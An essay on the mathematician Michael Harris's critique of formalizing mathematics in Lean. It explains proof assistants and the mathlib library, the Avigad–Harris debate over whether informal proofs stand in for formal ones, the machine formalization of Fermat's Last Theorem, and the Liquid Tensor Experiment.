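# Michael Harris on Lean, mathlib and the formal verification of mathematics

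## Michael Harris and computer-checked proof

Michael Harris is a number theorist at Columbia University who also writes about how machines are affecting his profession. He received his doctorate from Harvard in 1977 under Barry Mazur and worked at Brandeis and Université Paris-Diderot before moving to Columbia, according to the Helix Center's *Michael Harris*. His research belongs mostly to the Langlands program, a set of conjectures linking number theory to the study of symmetry. With Richard Taylor he proved the local Langlands conjecture for general linear groups, which matches representations of Galois groups with representations of matrix groups over p-adic fields. With Taylor and others he also proved the Sato–Tate conjecture, which describes how the number of solutions of certain cubic equations modulo a prime fluctuates as the prime varies. He and Taylor shared the Clay Research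 Award in 2007. In his book *Mathematics without Apologies* (2015), he asks what pure mathematicians value in their work and spends much of the book disputing easy claims that mathematics is "useful". Since 2021 he has written Silicon Reckoner, a newsletter described on his Columbia page as "opinionated".

The newsletter is about the mechanization of mathematics, Harris's broad term for handing mathematical work to machines. This includes formalization, the translation of definitions and proofs into a language that a program can check. Harris has had a long argument about formalization with the people who do it.

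### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematicians publish informal proofs, which mix ordinary language with notation and skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. Other mathematicians decide whether to accept them. A formal proof is a sequence of formulas in a symbolic language, each either an axiom or a consequence of earlier formulas by a fixed rule. For a serious theorem, such a proof would be far too long for almost anyone to write by hand. A proof assistant makes the task feasible by letting a person write definitions and proofs in the program's language, while the program checks every step. Several of these programs, including Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Mizar, have large libraries. Most mathematicians who formalize proofs now use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began in 2013.

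A very small theorem is enough to see how it works: for natural numbers, a + b = b + a. Lean builds the natural numbers from a starting object, `zero`, and an operation `succ` that takes each number to the next, as the Lean community's *The Natural Numbers and Induction in Lean* explains. Two rules then define addition. Adding 0 on the right changes nothing, so a + 0 = a. Adding the successor of b gives the successor of the sum, so a + succ b = succ (a + b). Both rules work on the second number only, and so the symmetry of addition needs a proof. This version follows the tutorial *Let's Learn Lean*, with the names from Lean's own library:

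```lean
theorem my_add_comm (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  induction b with
  | zero => rw [Nat.add_zero, Nat.zero_add]
  | succ b ih => rw [Nat.add_succ, Nat.succ_add, ih]
```

The first line is the statement. Everything after `by` is the proof, which uses induction on b. When b is zero, the goal is a + 0 = 0 + a. The command `rw` (for "rewrite") turns the left side into a by the definition of addition, and the right side into a by an earlier theorem, `Nat.zero_add`, which is itself proved by induction. In the other case, Lean supplies the hypothesis `ih`, that a + b = b + a, and the goal is the same equation for the successor of b. Two rewrites turn the sides into succ (a + b) and succ (b + a). Rewriting with `ih` then makes them identical, which completes the proof.

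Commands such as `induction` and `rw` are called tactics. They are small programs that each produce a piece of a long expression in Lean's underlying logic, a type theory in which a proposition is a type and a proof is an object of that type. A much smaller program, the kernel, verifies that the type of the finished expression is exactly the proposition in the first line. For commutativity, according to the lecture notes *Introduction to Lean*, the expression contains an induction principle, a rule for replacing equals by equals, and the names of the earlier lemmas. Nobody has to trust the tactics, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. According to Lean's manual, a faulty tactic may fail to produce a proof, but it cannot threaten the soundness of the system. A fault in the kernel could make the system unsound, so programmers have written independent kernels, in Rust and in Lean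 itself, and the Lean developers count on disagreements between them to expose bugs.

So users don't have to trust a great deal of the code, but they do have to trust the kernel and the axioms, which any user can list for a given theorem. They also have to check that the statement means what it is supposed to mean. If the author had mistakenly defined addition so that every sum was 0, a + b = b + a would still be a theorem, with an even shorter proof, and the kernel would accept it. According to Lean's reference manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

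The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give an example in which someone means to prove that every prime greater than 2 is odd, but writes a theorem about a prime p with the hypothesis p = 4. Lean accepts the theorem because no such prime exists and the conclusion follows from the contradiction. Other mistakes are harder to spot than this one. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so by convention log 0 and x/0 are 0, and 3 − 5 is 0 in the natural numbers. A formal statement can therefore look like the textbook's but differ from it in these cases, and only a person who reads the statement and the definitions it relies on can notice the difference.

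A proof assistant also cannot show whether a theorem is worth proving. Alex Kontorovich, a Rutgers mathematician and an advocate of Lean, pointed out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but no journal would publish that result.

### mathlib and the people who run it

A proof about addition needs almost no preparation, but a theorem from current research may rest on hundreds of definitions, each of which rests on others. mathlib, Lean's shared library, has collected such definitions since 2017 so that mathematicians don't have to write them out again for every project. Mathematicians can and do add their own definitions in separate projects, so Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026) goes too far in saying that a new proof in Lean can use only what the library already holds. In practice, though, mathlib determines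 which definitions people use, because someone whose definition of a manifold differs from mathlib's can't use its theorems about manifolds, at least until somebody proves that the two definitions agree.

The maintainers of mathlib want a single library in which everything is compatible because any part of mathematics might turn out to be useful in combination with any other, as the maintainer Michael Rothgang explained in his Berlin talk *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026). This policy favours very general definitions. The library has no separate definition of a vector space, which is a module over a field. It has no definition of an algebraic variety either, so users must say which kind of scheme they mean. Its manifolds are more general than those in any textbook. A mathematician used to the usual definitions must do some translation before proving anything.

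Mathlib's definitions also change. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes generalizations and reorganizations as "exceedingly common", and each one can break proofs that relied on the old version, both in the library and in projects that depend on it. Renaming is easy to handle because the old name still works for several months and triggers a warning that points to the new one. Deeper changes take more work to repair, and a project that falls too far behind may never get its results into mathlib.

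Anyone can propose or comment on a change to mathlib, including its definition of a manifold, but only a maintainer can give final approval. In August 2026 there were 28 maintainers, and 32 reviewers who could recommend changes to them. According to the Lean community's *Mathlib maintainers*, current maintainers invite new ones, and terms last two years and are expected to be renewed. Most maintainers hold university posts. Others work for the Mathlib Initiative, which started in September 2025, or for companies, including Google DeepMind and the AI start-up Harmonic. Rothgang says they try to avoid majority votes and look for consensus, almost always in public.

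By most accounts this works well. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins told Quanta Magazine that the process is largely democratic, but she also noted that a single decision has to be made even when several definitions would be correct, which leaves some people unhappy. Informal mathematics doesn't require that choice, since two books can define the same word differently.

The library has nevertheless grown quickly. At the end of 2021, the year Harris started his newsletter, it held 72,847 theorems and 24,861 definitions by 209 contributors, according to the Lean community's *2021*. By August 2026, Rothgang reported, it had about 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors. The number of theorems had nearly quadrupled in under five years. The definition count is somewhat inflated because Lean generates many definitions automatically.

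### Checking, finding and translating

News reports about computers and proof tend not to distinguish between checking, finding and translating a proof. Lean's kernel checks proofs, and this involves no AI. Finding a proof means coming up with an argument that nobody had. Translating means rewriting an informal statement or argument in Lean's language, which is usually called autoformalization when an AI system does it.

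The odd order theorem says that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved it on paper in the 1960s. By 2012 a team had translated their proof into Rocq, which checked it. The theorem now also appears in Rothgang's list of AI formalizations, so it has been formalized more than once, each time after it was already known to be true.

Machines can also find proofs that no proof assistant checks. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, with prose solutions marked by human graders. ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved five of the same six problems in Lean. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* rightly warns against treating these as one achievement, since only the Lean proofs came with a formal guarantee. More recent work often combines the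 two approaches. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, and formulated the results fully in Lean, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports. The Lean version is a reason to believe the proof, but a person or machine still had to find it.

Errors get through most easily when a statement is translated into Lean. If an AI system proposes a bad proof of a fixed statement, the kernel rejects it and only computing time is lost, but if the system mistranslates the statement, the kernel may well accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof translated on the order of a million competition problems into Lean for its own training, far more than any mathematician is going to read. Checking a single important theorem is simpler, though tedious, because people can read the main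 statement and the definitions behind it, preferably ones that mathlib's reviewers have already checked.

### What Harris says he is arguing with

Harris questions what "better" means in claims that mechanization will make mathematics better; he does not complain that Lean makes mistakes. In the opening post of Silicon Reckoner, he promised never to claim any technical understanding of proof checkers, never to predict that mathematicians would refuse to adopt them, and to present the positions he disagrees with in their strongest form. He observed that nearly everyone who writes about mechanization presents it as a way for mathematics to get better at reaching its goals. But a change as radical as its promoters expect would alter the goals too, so anyone who asks whether the result is better mathematics has to say whether they are judging by the present standard or the one mechanization would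 bring in. Harris concludes only that mathematics as people now understand it cannot settle the matter alone, not that the change would be bad.

Lean users discussed the newsletter on their public chat forum, some of them with irritation. Harris found the discussion early in 2022 and answered in Silicon Reckoner's *Replies to my fan mail*, which is still the clearest account of his aims. "Silicon Reckoner is not about you!" he told them. He was writing largely for colleagues in the humanities, many of whom, he thinks, picture mathematics as a cold machine for producing certainties. He criticizes the rhetoric of promoters of mechanization and the journalists who cover them, which reinforces that picture. He finds the purest form of the picture in what he calls the Central Dogma, the claim that a statement is a theorem if and only if its formal counterpart has a formal proof.

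In the post, Harris has no objection to people finding formalizing interesting, instructive or fun: "your pleasures are none of my business". He opposes the view that mathematicians are wrong not to formalize and that sooner or later they will have to, though he conceded that nobody in the chat was actually advocating it. When Filippo Nuccio, now one of mathlib's maintainers, objected to a sentence in which Harris spoke for pure mathematicians in general, Harris agreed that he had no right to do so.

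Harris described his own feeling as "boredom", although some readers had thought he was afraid. He wrote that programming would give him about as much satisfaction as weeding the garden, without the fresh air. He is interested instead in mechanization as a social phenomenon, and in how it acquires a vocabulary, a set of values and funding. He admits he is worried that the money comes increasingly from technology companies whose power he distrusts.

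Harris's objections to formalization now go beyond boredom. In the 2022 post he already suggested that people who dislike ambiguity take refuge in the "empty certainties of symbolic logic", though he partly withdrew the remark in a footnote, saying it was too much fun to leave out. His tone had hardened by the summer of 2026, when he wrote in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!* that formalizing mathematical research is almost always "stultifying and a waste of time". He was considering a notice in his future articles forbidding anyone to formalize them. He knew he could not enforce it, but he wanted to show that people can still make decisions about the future of mathematics. He also expected formalized mathematics to end up serving autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Someone who was merely bored by formalization would not think of forbidding others to formalize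 his papers, and "a waste of time" is a judgment on the activity itself, whatever anyone says in its favour.

Harris and the people he criticizes disagree on three questions. The first is whether an informal proof merely stands in for a formal one, as the Central Dogma implies. The second is what mathematicians learned from the Liquid Tensor Experiment, the project that checked a theorem of Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze in Lean. The third is whether formal proof will become the norm, as Vladimir Voevodsky hoped when he designed his univalent foundations for use with proof assistants, and whether it should.

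## Whether an informal proof stands in for a formal one

Harris found the claim he calls the Central Dogma in the work of Jeremy Avigad, a philosopher and logician at Carnegie Mellon University who also works on formalization. Avigad stated it explicitly, using the words "if and only if", in *Reliability of mathematical inference* (2019), where he defended what philosophers call the standard view. On this view, a referee who judges a proof correct is right if and only if a formal proof exists, whatever the referee had in mind. The view does not require mathematicians to think about formal proofs, and most of them never do.

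### Avigad's case

Avigad argues that anyone who offers a proof has to be ready to answer questions, such as what a term means or why a step follows. Each answer can prompt another question, but if the proof is correct and its author is capable, the questions end at terms nobody needs explained and steps nobody disputes. Logicians have shown how to derive such steps from axioms. The philosopher Jody Azzouni had earlier used a similar view to explain why mathematicians so reliably agree about which proofs are correct. In his account, the proofs they accept are those that point to a formal proof.

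An obvious objection is that most mathematicians can't state the axioms of any formal system. Avigad compares the axioms to the foundations of a building, which its occupants visit only when something goes wrong. The existence of several rival foundations doesn't much matter to him either, since mathematicians can generally translate one into another. He also appeals to experience with proof assistants. People formalizing a theorem wonder how long it will take, and perhaps whether the published proof is right, but not whether a correct proof can be formalized. They treat any gap they find as a gap in the paper.

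Avigad himself raises the most serious difficulty. A single wrong step invalidates a formal proof. If a reader has a 1% chance of misjudging each step, the chance of judging 100 steps correctly is about 37%, and for 400 steps it is less than 2%. Even a straightforward result in elementary number theory can take thousands of steps from the axioms of set theory. So it is hard to see how a fallible referee, reading a text that omits most of those steps, could have good reason to believe that a flawless formal proof exists.

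He answers that mathematicians don't check a proof as one long chain. They divide it into lemmas that they can repair separately, compare it with arguments they already trust, and test it on examples. Suppose an argument about groups uses the equation (ab)² = a²b². An experienced reader might think of an equilateral triangle and let a and b be two different flips of it. Doing either flip twice changes nothing, so a²b² leaves the triangle as it was. But ab rotates the triangle by a third of a turn, so (ab)² does not return it to its starting position. The reader can see within seconds, without consulting the axioms, that the step is wrong unless the author has assumed that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Having several routes to the same result also helps. If three independent routes each have a one in four chance of failing, all three fail only one time in 64.

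So Avigad can accept understanding, analogy and pictures as the means by which fallible people reach reliable judgments. This makes his position harder to attack than the "if and only if" suggests.

### Proof as a social process

Harris took the name from Francis Crick's central dogma of molecular biology, which holds that sequence information can pass from nucleic acids into proteins but cannot pass back out of them. Geneticists learned less about living things from the whole human genome than they had hoped. Harris thinks formal proofs are similarly limited as a guide to mathematics, at least if one pictures mathematics as a living community rather than a body of texts.

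The mathematician Timothy Gowers had written that anyone who has formalized a proof in Coq or Lean has definitely got a proof. In a 2022 essay on the subject, Harris agreed that this was scarcely controversial, but he objected to treating a proof as an artifact, something one has "got". He prefers to think of a proof as a social process. In his 2021 talk *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?*, he had suggested that "the goal of mathematics is to convert rigorous proofs to heuristics". Heuristics are informal principles that experts use to judge what to expect and what to try. They help mathematicians find new rigorous proofs, from which they extract new heuristics. If this is right, a proof from which nobody learns anything does not serve its main purpose, even if every line is correct.

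In the talk he also said that mathematicians admire a proof for its beauty, the understanding it gives and its influence on later work. He added that "one hopes" the proof is also valid in some approximation to the formal sense, but that validity is almost always routine for mathematicians. Avigad's article is about why validity should be routine when small errors add up so quickly, and Harris does not offer an explanation of his own.

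His main example is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Harris expects that ten number theorists asked to write out the proof as a sequence of logical deductions would produce ten different versions. Each version would leave out some details, and each author would correctly call the result "Wiles's proof". Harris concludes that Wiles's published text is the starting point of an open-ended dialogue and was never meant to be a self-contained artifact.

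The example does show that number theorists don't identify a proof by its exact sequence of steps. If an informal proof were shorthand for one formal proof, the ten would have written ten different proofs. But Avigad expects a correct informal proof to have many formalizations, and he sees this as a strength of the informal proof because the reader needs only one of them to work.

The example also assumes that all ten versions are right. In the summer of 1993, ten experts might have written ten versions of the proof that Wiles had just announced, all with the same gap. According to a history of the theorem by the AI company Anthropic, a reviewer's question exposed the gap two months into the checking, and Wiles needed another year and Richard Taylor's help to get round it. The question arose in the kind of dialogue Harris describes, but it showed that the proof was incorrect.

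Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist who shares some of Harris's concerns, has a better example from his own research. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, he recalls that he and his co-authors worked out much of the theory of "hyperspherical varieties" before they had the five axioms that now define them. They had plenty of examples, some operations for making new ones, and a list of properties that every example ought to have. Venkatesh says that they could have turned this material into a formal definition, though with difficulty, so Avigad could reply that a formal counterpart was available in principle. But it is hard to maintain that their confidence depended on formal proofs about a definition that nobody had yet chosen.

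### Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024. Taylor, Harris's collaborator, planned most of the route, a modern variant of the original proof, according to Imperial's *Fermat's Last Theorem*. Buzzard's grant runs until September 2029, and he promised the funder only that he would reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. In 2026 he was lecturing on a detailed proof that a precise list of those results implies Fermat's theorem. He wrote in his slides, *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (2026), that he had seen nothing in the proof that particularly worried him.

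In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete formalization of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its AI model Claude wrote it in 11 days, running as dozens of agents in parallel. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, over five times as many as mathlib. It assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the final theorem is mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's technical note, people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Claude built on mathlib and on Buzzard's project.

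The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool on it himself. In *FLT*, a post on his blog Xena, he congratulated Anthropic and explained that Claude had formalized a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor instead of following Buzzard's own route. This adds an eleventh version of the proof to Harris's ten, and number theorists will presumably call it Wiles's proof too. Buzzard is continuing his own project. He wrote that Claude had gone further than he had promised to go, but that he had also promised contributions to Lean's library.

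Avigad's view implies that if number theorists were right to accept Wiles's proof in 1995, then a formal proof existed, and Claude has now found one. This supports the standard view, though hardly anyone expected that view to fail here. The result also fits Harris's view. The Next Web reports that Buzzard thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from it, and it is hard to imagine anyone learning number theory by reading 13 million lines of Lean.

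### Theorem 2.5.6

Harris's other example is his own experience with a new preprint, which said that something "contradicts Harris's Theorem 2.5.6". He had published the theorem more than thirty years earlier. When he opened his old paper, he could no longer follow the notation, and he thought it would take him weeks to reconstruct the argument. The preprint was no easier. It ran to nearly 100 pages and relied on more than 100 other publications. One of its claims looked too general to be true, and Harris was writing to one of the authors about it when he realized that he had misread the sentence about his theorem. The sentence was the last step of a proof by contradiction. The authors had assumed the opposite of what they wanted to prove, derived something absurd, and cited his theorem to show that it was absurd.

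A heuristic had corrected Harris's misunderstanding. The preprint concerned unitary representations, which realize the elements of a group as length-preserving transformations of a space. Mathematicians classify these representations by parameters, and the authors had deduced that one parameter could be arbitrarily large if their assumption held. But a basic principle of the subject is that this parameter is bounded. Theorem 2.5.6 states this principle precisely for one case. Harris understood the argument once he saw that the authors could just as well have cited the principle instead of the theorem. He stresses that he did not think of the Central Dogma at all.

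This is a convincing account of how an expert reads. Checking the preprint line by line would have been a very slow way to find out what that sentence meant. But the heuristic told Harris only what the authors were claiming, not whether the other 99 pages were right. His mistake would also be difficult to make in a proof assistant such as Lean, which displays the assumptions in force at every step. And his panic fits Avigad's view quite well, because dialogue could not have saved his theorem if the preprint really had refuted it. Avigad could even count the heuristic as one of his redundant routes, since it led to the same conclusion as Theorem 2.5.6 without the forgotten details.

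In January 2022, Harris doubted that an AI system could find the correct reading by common sense, as he had. That doubt has since become harder to defend. Wiles's proof is also a proof by contradiction, in which a counterexample to Fermat's theorem would produce a cubic curve that cannot exist, and Claude followed an exposition of it well enough to write the whole proof in Lean.

### A value or a "point of view"

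Harris accepts formalism, as he accepts formalizing for fun, as long as it remains a value. He uses "value" to mean something a person may live by without expecting everyone else to, and he compares formalism held this way to an ethics based on religion. He objects when its adherents treat it as universally valid, which makes it what he calls a "point of view". He suspects that mathematicians are especially prone to this. A successful proof brings the rare experience of having everybody agree that you are right, and some people come to crave it.

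The distinction is an effective reply to anyone who tells mathematicians that they ought to formalize, but it is less effective against Avigad. He is making a claim about what it means for a proof to be correct. If the claim is true, it applies to Harris's proofs too, but it doesn't oblige anyone to formalize them. Avigad also allows that philosophers of mathematics may have paid too much attention to proof, and he welcomes work on other kinds of understanding.

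Harris later partly retracted his description of Avigad's passage, which he had called "militant but unsubstantiated" in the essay. After Avigad commented on Zulip, the Lean community's forum, Harris wrote in Silicon Reckoner that he was sorry if he had caused offence, but that each word had a precise meaning for him and he would justify it. He eventually added a footnote to the essay withdrawing "militant" and apologizing to Avigad for misrepresenting his intentions. He still defends "unsubstantiated", but only if Avigad meant to describe what mathematicians actually do rather than to offer a philosopher's rational reconstruction. Avigad does write that philosophy should give an idealized account of mathematics, so by Harris's own condition most of the charge no longer applies. Some of it may still apply, because Avigad also draws on what mathematicians do when they disagree about a proof.

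Harris also replied by name to several people on Zulip who had other complaints. Patrick Massot, as Harris understood him, had read an early post as an attack on joyless people who mechanize mathematics. Harris replied that he had objected only to hiring actual machines as colleagues if they don't enjoy the work, and diagnosed Massot with "Selective Reading Syndrome". Filippo Nuccio disliked the sentence saying that pure mathematicians value a kind of understanding whose worth the market does not determine. Harris conceded the point, and had already called the sentence "abusive and rather underhanded" on his blog 11 months before Nuccio complained.

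Anne Baanen, who later co-wrote *Growing Mathlib*, partly defended Harris. Baanen agreed that formalism is an ideology that not everybody accepts, but distinguished it from formalization, which is an activity. Harris conceded that his label blurred the two, "perhaps abusively", and said he couldn't think of a snappier title. Baanen also asked what was new, since L. E. J. Brouwer could have written much the same essay against David Hilbert a century ago. Harris answered that Brouwer and Hilbert were responding to a perceived crisis that mobilized the leading mathematicians of their time, whereas formalization was "a marginal concern". That was fair in early 2022, but it would be harder to defend now that a machine has formalized Fermat's Last Theorem.

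A computer scientist who posted as Mac came closest to the question of what a proof is, hoping that mathematics follows objectively from its principles and is more than rhetorical consensus. Harris replied that philosophers have always wanted to separate logic from rhetoric and that every attempt has failed. He added that writing down a good definition, which Peter Scholze says he cares about most, is creative rather than logical or rhetorical. Harris is right about definitions but claims too much about logic, because once people have fixed a formal statement and the axioms, Lean's kernel can check a proof of it without relying on anyone's opinion.

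### A proof that no system captures

James Weatherall, a philosopher, and Jesse Wolfson, a mathematician, both at the University of California, Irvine, have argued against the standard view more carefully than Harris. They posted a first version of their paper in 2024 and presented the argument in a guest post on Harris's newsletter. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026), they argue that a formally correct proof can still be useless to mathematicians, for instance because it is about something that interests nobody. Most defenders of the standard view would agree. Weatherall and Wolfson also argue, more controversially, that a piece of mathematics can be valuable without being formally correct.

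Weatherall and Wolfson doubt that anyone could produce an accepted proof that nobody can formalize, and they offer none themselves. The standard view requires only that a proof can be formalized in some system, and if the existing systems fell short, logicians could look for a new one. But no single system is enough for every proof. Kurt Gödel showed that the usual axioms of arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency, assuming they are consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved their consistency by adding a stronger form of induction, and mathematicians value his proof even though it cannot be carried out in the system it is about.

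They then reverse the standard view, arguing that mathematical logic is a mathematical theory of what mathematicians do, just as a theory of gravitation is a theory of what planets do. In their view, correct proofs can be formalized because logicians designed their systems to capture them. When astronomers found that Mercury's orbit departs slightly from the Newtonian prediction, nobody concluded that the orbit was wrong.

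Weatherall and Wolfson therefore imagine that mathematicians accept a result that no known system can formalize. A strict defender of the standard view would have to say that the mathematicians had gone wrong. Weatherall and Wolfson expect that logicians would instead be excited and look for a system that could accommodate the result. In the comments under the guest post, Wolfson compared the case to the Dirac delta function, which physicists used successfully before anyone had a rigorous treatment of it. He regarded the missing treatment as a problem for mathematics, not physics. He argued that if logicians did extend their systems this way, the standard view would be either false, because the accepted proof had no formal counterpart at first, or vacuous, because "formal" would now mean whatever it took to include the proof.

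That is a good argument against treating today's systems as the final judge. But the situation has not arisen, and Wolfson says he knows of no counterexample to the claim that any rigorous proof can be formalized with enough effort. Both sides can explain the lack of a known counterexample. Avigad says that correct proofs are those with formal counterparts, while Weatherall and Wolfson say that logicians built the counterparts to fit the proofs.

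In the comments, the computer scientist Ernest Davis called formalization a red herring. Weatherall and Wolfson rely heavily on examples of fruitful errors, such as Henri Poincaré's 1895 paper, which launched algebraic topology but was full of mistakes. Poincaré wrongly claimed that any three-dimensional space with the same homology as a sphere (roughly, the same pattern of holes) must be a sphere. His discovery of a counterexample led him to the Poincaré conjecture, which occupied topologists for a century. Davis pointed out that Poincaré's arguments were neither formal nor rigorous, so if they show that mathematicians can do without formal proof, they also show that mathematicians can do without rigor. He asked whether Weatherall and Wolfson were prepared to say so.

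Wolfson answered that mathematicians usually judge rigor in hindsight: Cauchy thought his arguments were rigorous, and only later did others find the problems. In the paper, Weatherall and Wolfson call the worry serious and grant that an incorrect proof cannot justify anything by itself. They think the value lies in the whole process of finding, criticizing and repairing arguments, which needs correct proofs in the end. This is reasonable, but it means Poincaré's mistakes can't be used against formal correctness in particular. Davis's objection doesn't apply to the thought experiment, however, because there the mathematicians have accepted the result as correct.

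Harris joined the discussion by noting that he had been writing about mechanization for four years without explaining what a machine is. He proposed a definition: "A *machine* is a device for eliminating ambiguity." He then restated this as a device for eliminating freedom. Lean is a machine in this sense, as is the *Éléments de mathématique*, the treatise in which the French group Bourbaki set out to rebuild mathematics from axioms. He added that no machine eliminates ambiguity completely, since someone could reprogram Lean to accept any sequence of formulas containing the word "elephant". He agreed that there are good reasons to give up the freedom to do that, or to change the meaning of "equivalence relation" in the middle of a sentence. But he thinks that a conversation about rigor should have been about human freedom all along.

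Another commenter, who is developing his own logic, replied that a washing machine gives him more freedom. Harris needs a further argument to show that ambiguity gives mathematicians freedom. Nobody misses being able to redefine "equivalence relation" partway through a proof, and because the meaning is fixed, strangers can build on each other's theorems. mathlib's definition of a manifold would have been a better example, because the maintainers have to make a choice that informal mathematics leaves open.

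## What the Liquid Tensor Experiment showed

The Liquid Tensor Experiment started from a proof that one of its own authors doubted, whereas nobody seriously doubted Wiles's proof by the time Claude formalized it. In a guest post on Buzzard's blog Xena on 5 December 2020, Peter Scholze, a number theorist in Bonn and a Fields medallist, challenged users of proof assistants to formalize a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He thought it might be his most important theorem to date, and he wanted to be sure it was correct.

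### The theorem

Clausen and Scholze want to replace topological spaces, the standard way to describe which points are close to each other, because they combine badly with algebra. For example, in the "discrete" real numbers, no point is close to any other. The map from the discrete reals to the ordinary reals that sends every number to itself is continuous, respects addition, and matches the two sets of numbers one to one. In ordinary algebra such a map would be an isomorphism, but this one isn't because its inverse is not continuous. Such failures undermine homological algebra, a large set of tools for comparing algebraic objects.

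Their replacement, the condensed set, records how profinite sets, which are limits of finite sets, map into a space. Infinite decimal expansions form a profinite set, since each digit has only ten possible values. Identifying expansions of the same number, such as 0.0999… and 0.1000…, turns that set into the interval from 0 to 1. In the condensed theory, the discrete reals and the ordinary reals differ by a third object. It has only one point, but profinite sets map into it in many ways, so it isn't zero and algebraists can work with it.

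All this suited the p-adic numbers, Scholze's usual subject, but the real numbers were harder. The notion of completeness that worked for the p-adics reduced the reals to zero, and another, based on ordinary measures, failed because combining two complete spaces could produce one that wasn't complete. Clausen and Scholze had to allow spaces whose unit balls are not convex. For example, suppose the size of a point (x, y) in the plane is |x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ, with p = 1/2. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have size 1, but the point halfway between them has size about 1.41, so it lies outside the unit ball. A p-Banach space is a complete space with a size that scales in this way, for some p between 0 and 1.

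The theorem in the challenge concerns two numbers with 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1, a profinite set S and a p-Banach space V:

Extⁱ(M(S), V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1.

Here M(S) is the space of p′-measures on S, which spread real-number weights over S, with p′ governing their size. Ext¹ classifies the ways to build a larger object that contains V and leaves M(S) when V is divided out. If Ext¹ is zero, the only way is to put V and M(S) side by side. The higher Ext groups measure subtler obstructions, and they are also zero.

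Clausen and Scholze call a space p-liquid if every map from a profinite set S into it extends in exactly one way to the p′-measures on S, for every p′ below p. Roughly, this means that one can integrate in it. They use the vanishing of the Ext groups to show that kernels, quotients and extensions of liquid spaces are again liquid, so the methods of algebra apply to real analysis. Clausen had already sketched proofs of basic results about compact complex manifolds in which the vanishing theorem was the only analytic input. Scholze wrote that the hope of using condensed mathematics in real functional analysis "stands or falls" with this theorem.

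### Scholze's doubts

Scholze had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof, "almost getting crazy over it". He thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. Study groups around the world were working through condensed mathematics, but as far as he knew, all of them had stopped short of this proof. Other mathematicians would use the theorem as a black box, so a mistake might never be found.

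Scholze also distrusted his own powers of persuasion. In the selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad he had twice received full marks for a wrong solution. Later he had what seemed to be a complete proof of the weight-monodromy conjecture, a problem in arithmetic geometry. Some top mathematicians accepted the proof before it turned out to contain a fatal mistake.

The argument gave Scholze further reason to worry. The real numbers don't break up into profinite pieces, so he and Clausen worked instead with series in a variable T with integer coefficients, and recovered the reals by setting T = 1/10, much as one reads a decimal. Limiting the size of each coefficient leaves finitely many choices for it, which gives the profinite pieces they needed. They then had to track the bounds through a long piece of homological algebra, choosing a hierarchy of constants in the right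 order. The central statement alternates "for all" and "there exists" three times over, and Scholze thought it might be the most logically involved statement he had ever proved.

### From the doubtful part to the whole theorem

The philosopher David Corfield publicized the challenge the next day in his post *The Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2020). Two days after that, Johan Commelin opened a Zulip channel for it. He confirmed in the Lean community's *stream events* (2020) that the name plays on that of the band Liquid Tension Experiment. Commelin led the project, and Scholze answered mathematical questions throughout.

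The team worked from a "blueprint", a detailed version of the proof in ordinary mathematical prose. *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* is based on Scholze's lecture notes, which Commelin and Patrick Massot edited and expanded. A blueprint breaks the argument into small lemmas, links each to its formal version, and shows which other lemmas it needs. In Lean, a contributor can state a lemma and write `sorry` in place of the proof. Others can then use the lemma while somebody else proves it, and the project is complete when no `sorry` remains. So a contributor could prove a lemma about norms without knowing what a liquid vector space was. The journalist Kevin Hartnett describes this division of labour in *The Proof in the Code* and notes that mathematicians can reassemble the pieces with confidence because the software has checked each one.

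The team reached its first milestone in about six months. On 5 June 2021 Scholze reported on Xena that Lean had verified the entire part of the argument he was unsure about. That part was the statement with the hierarchy of constants: for every m, there are bounds that work simultaneously for all finite sets S and all the spaces V under consideration. *Nature* covered the news on 18 June under the headline "Mathematicians welcome computer-assisted proof in 'grand unification' theory", as the American Mathematical Society's *Tony's Take August 2021* records.

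Lean had not yet checked the theorem in the challenge, though that headline might suggest it had. Nobody could yet state the theorem in Lean without unformalized assumptions, because the Ext groups of condensed abelian groups weren't fully available. The Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, an update written between the two milestones, lists what remained. Adam Topaz had recently proved a general result implying that condensed abelian groups form an abelian category, the setting that homological algebra requires. Filippo Nuccio was formalizing the passage from real measures to measures with values in the integer series. Others were building tools to connect the Ext groups to the part already checked.

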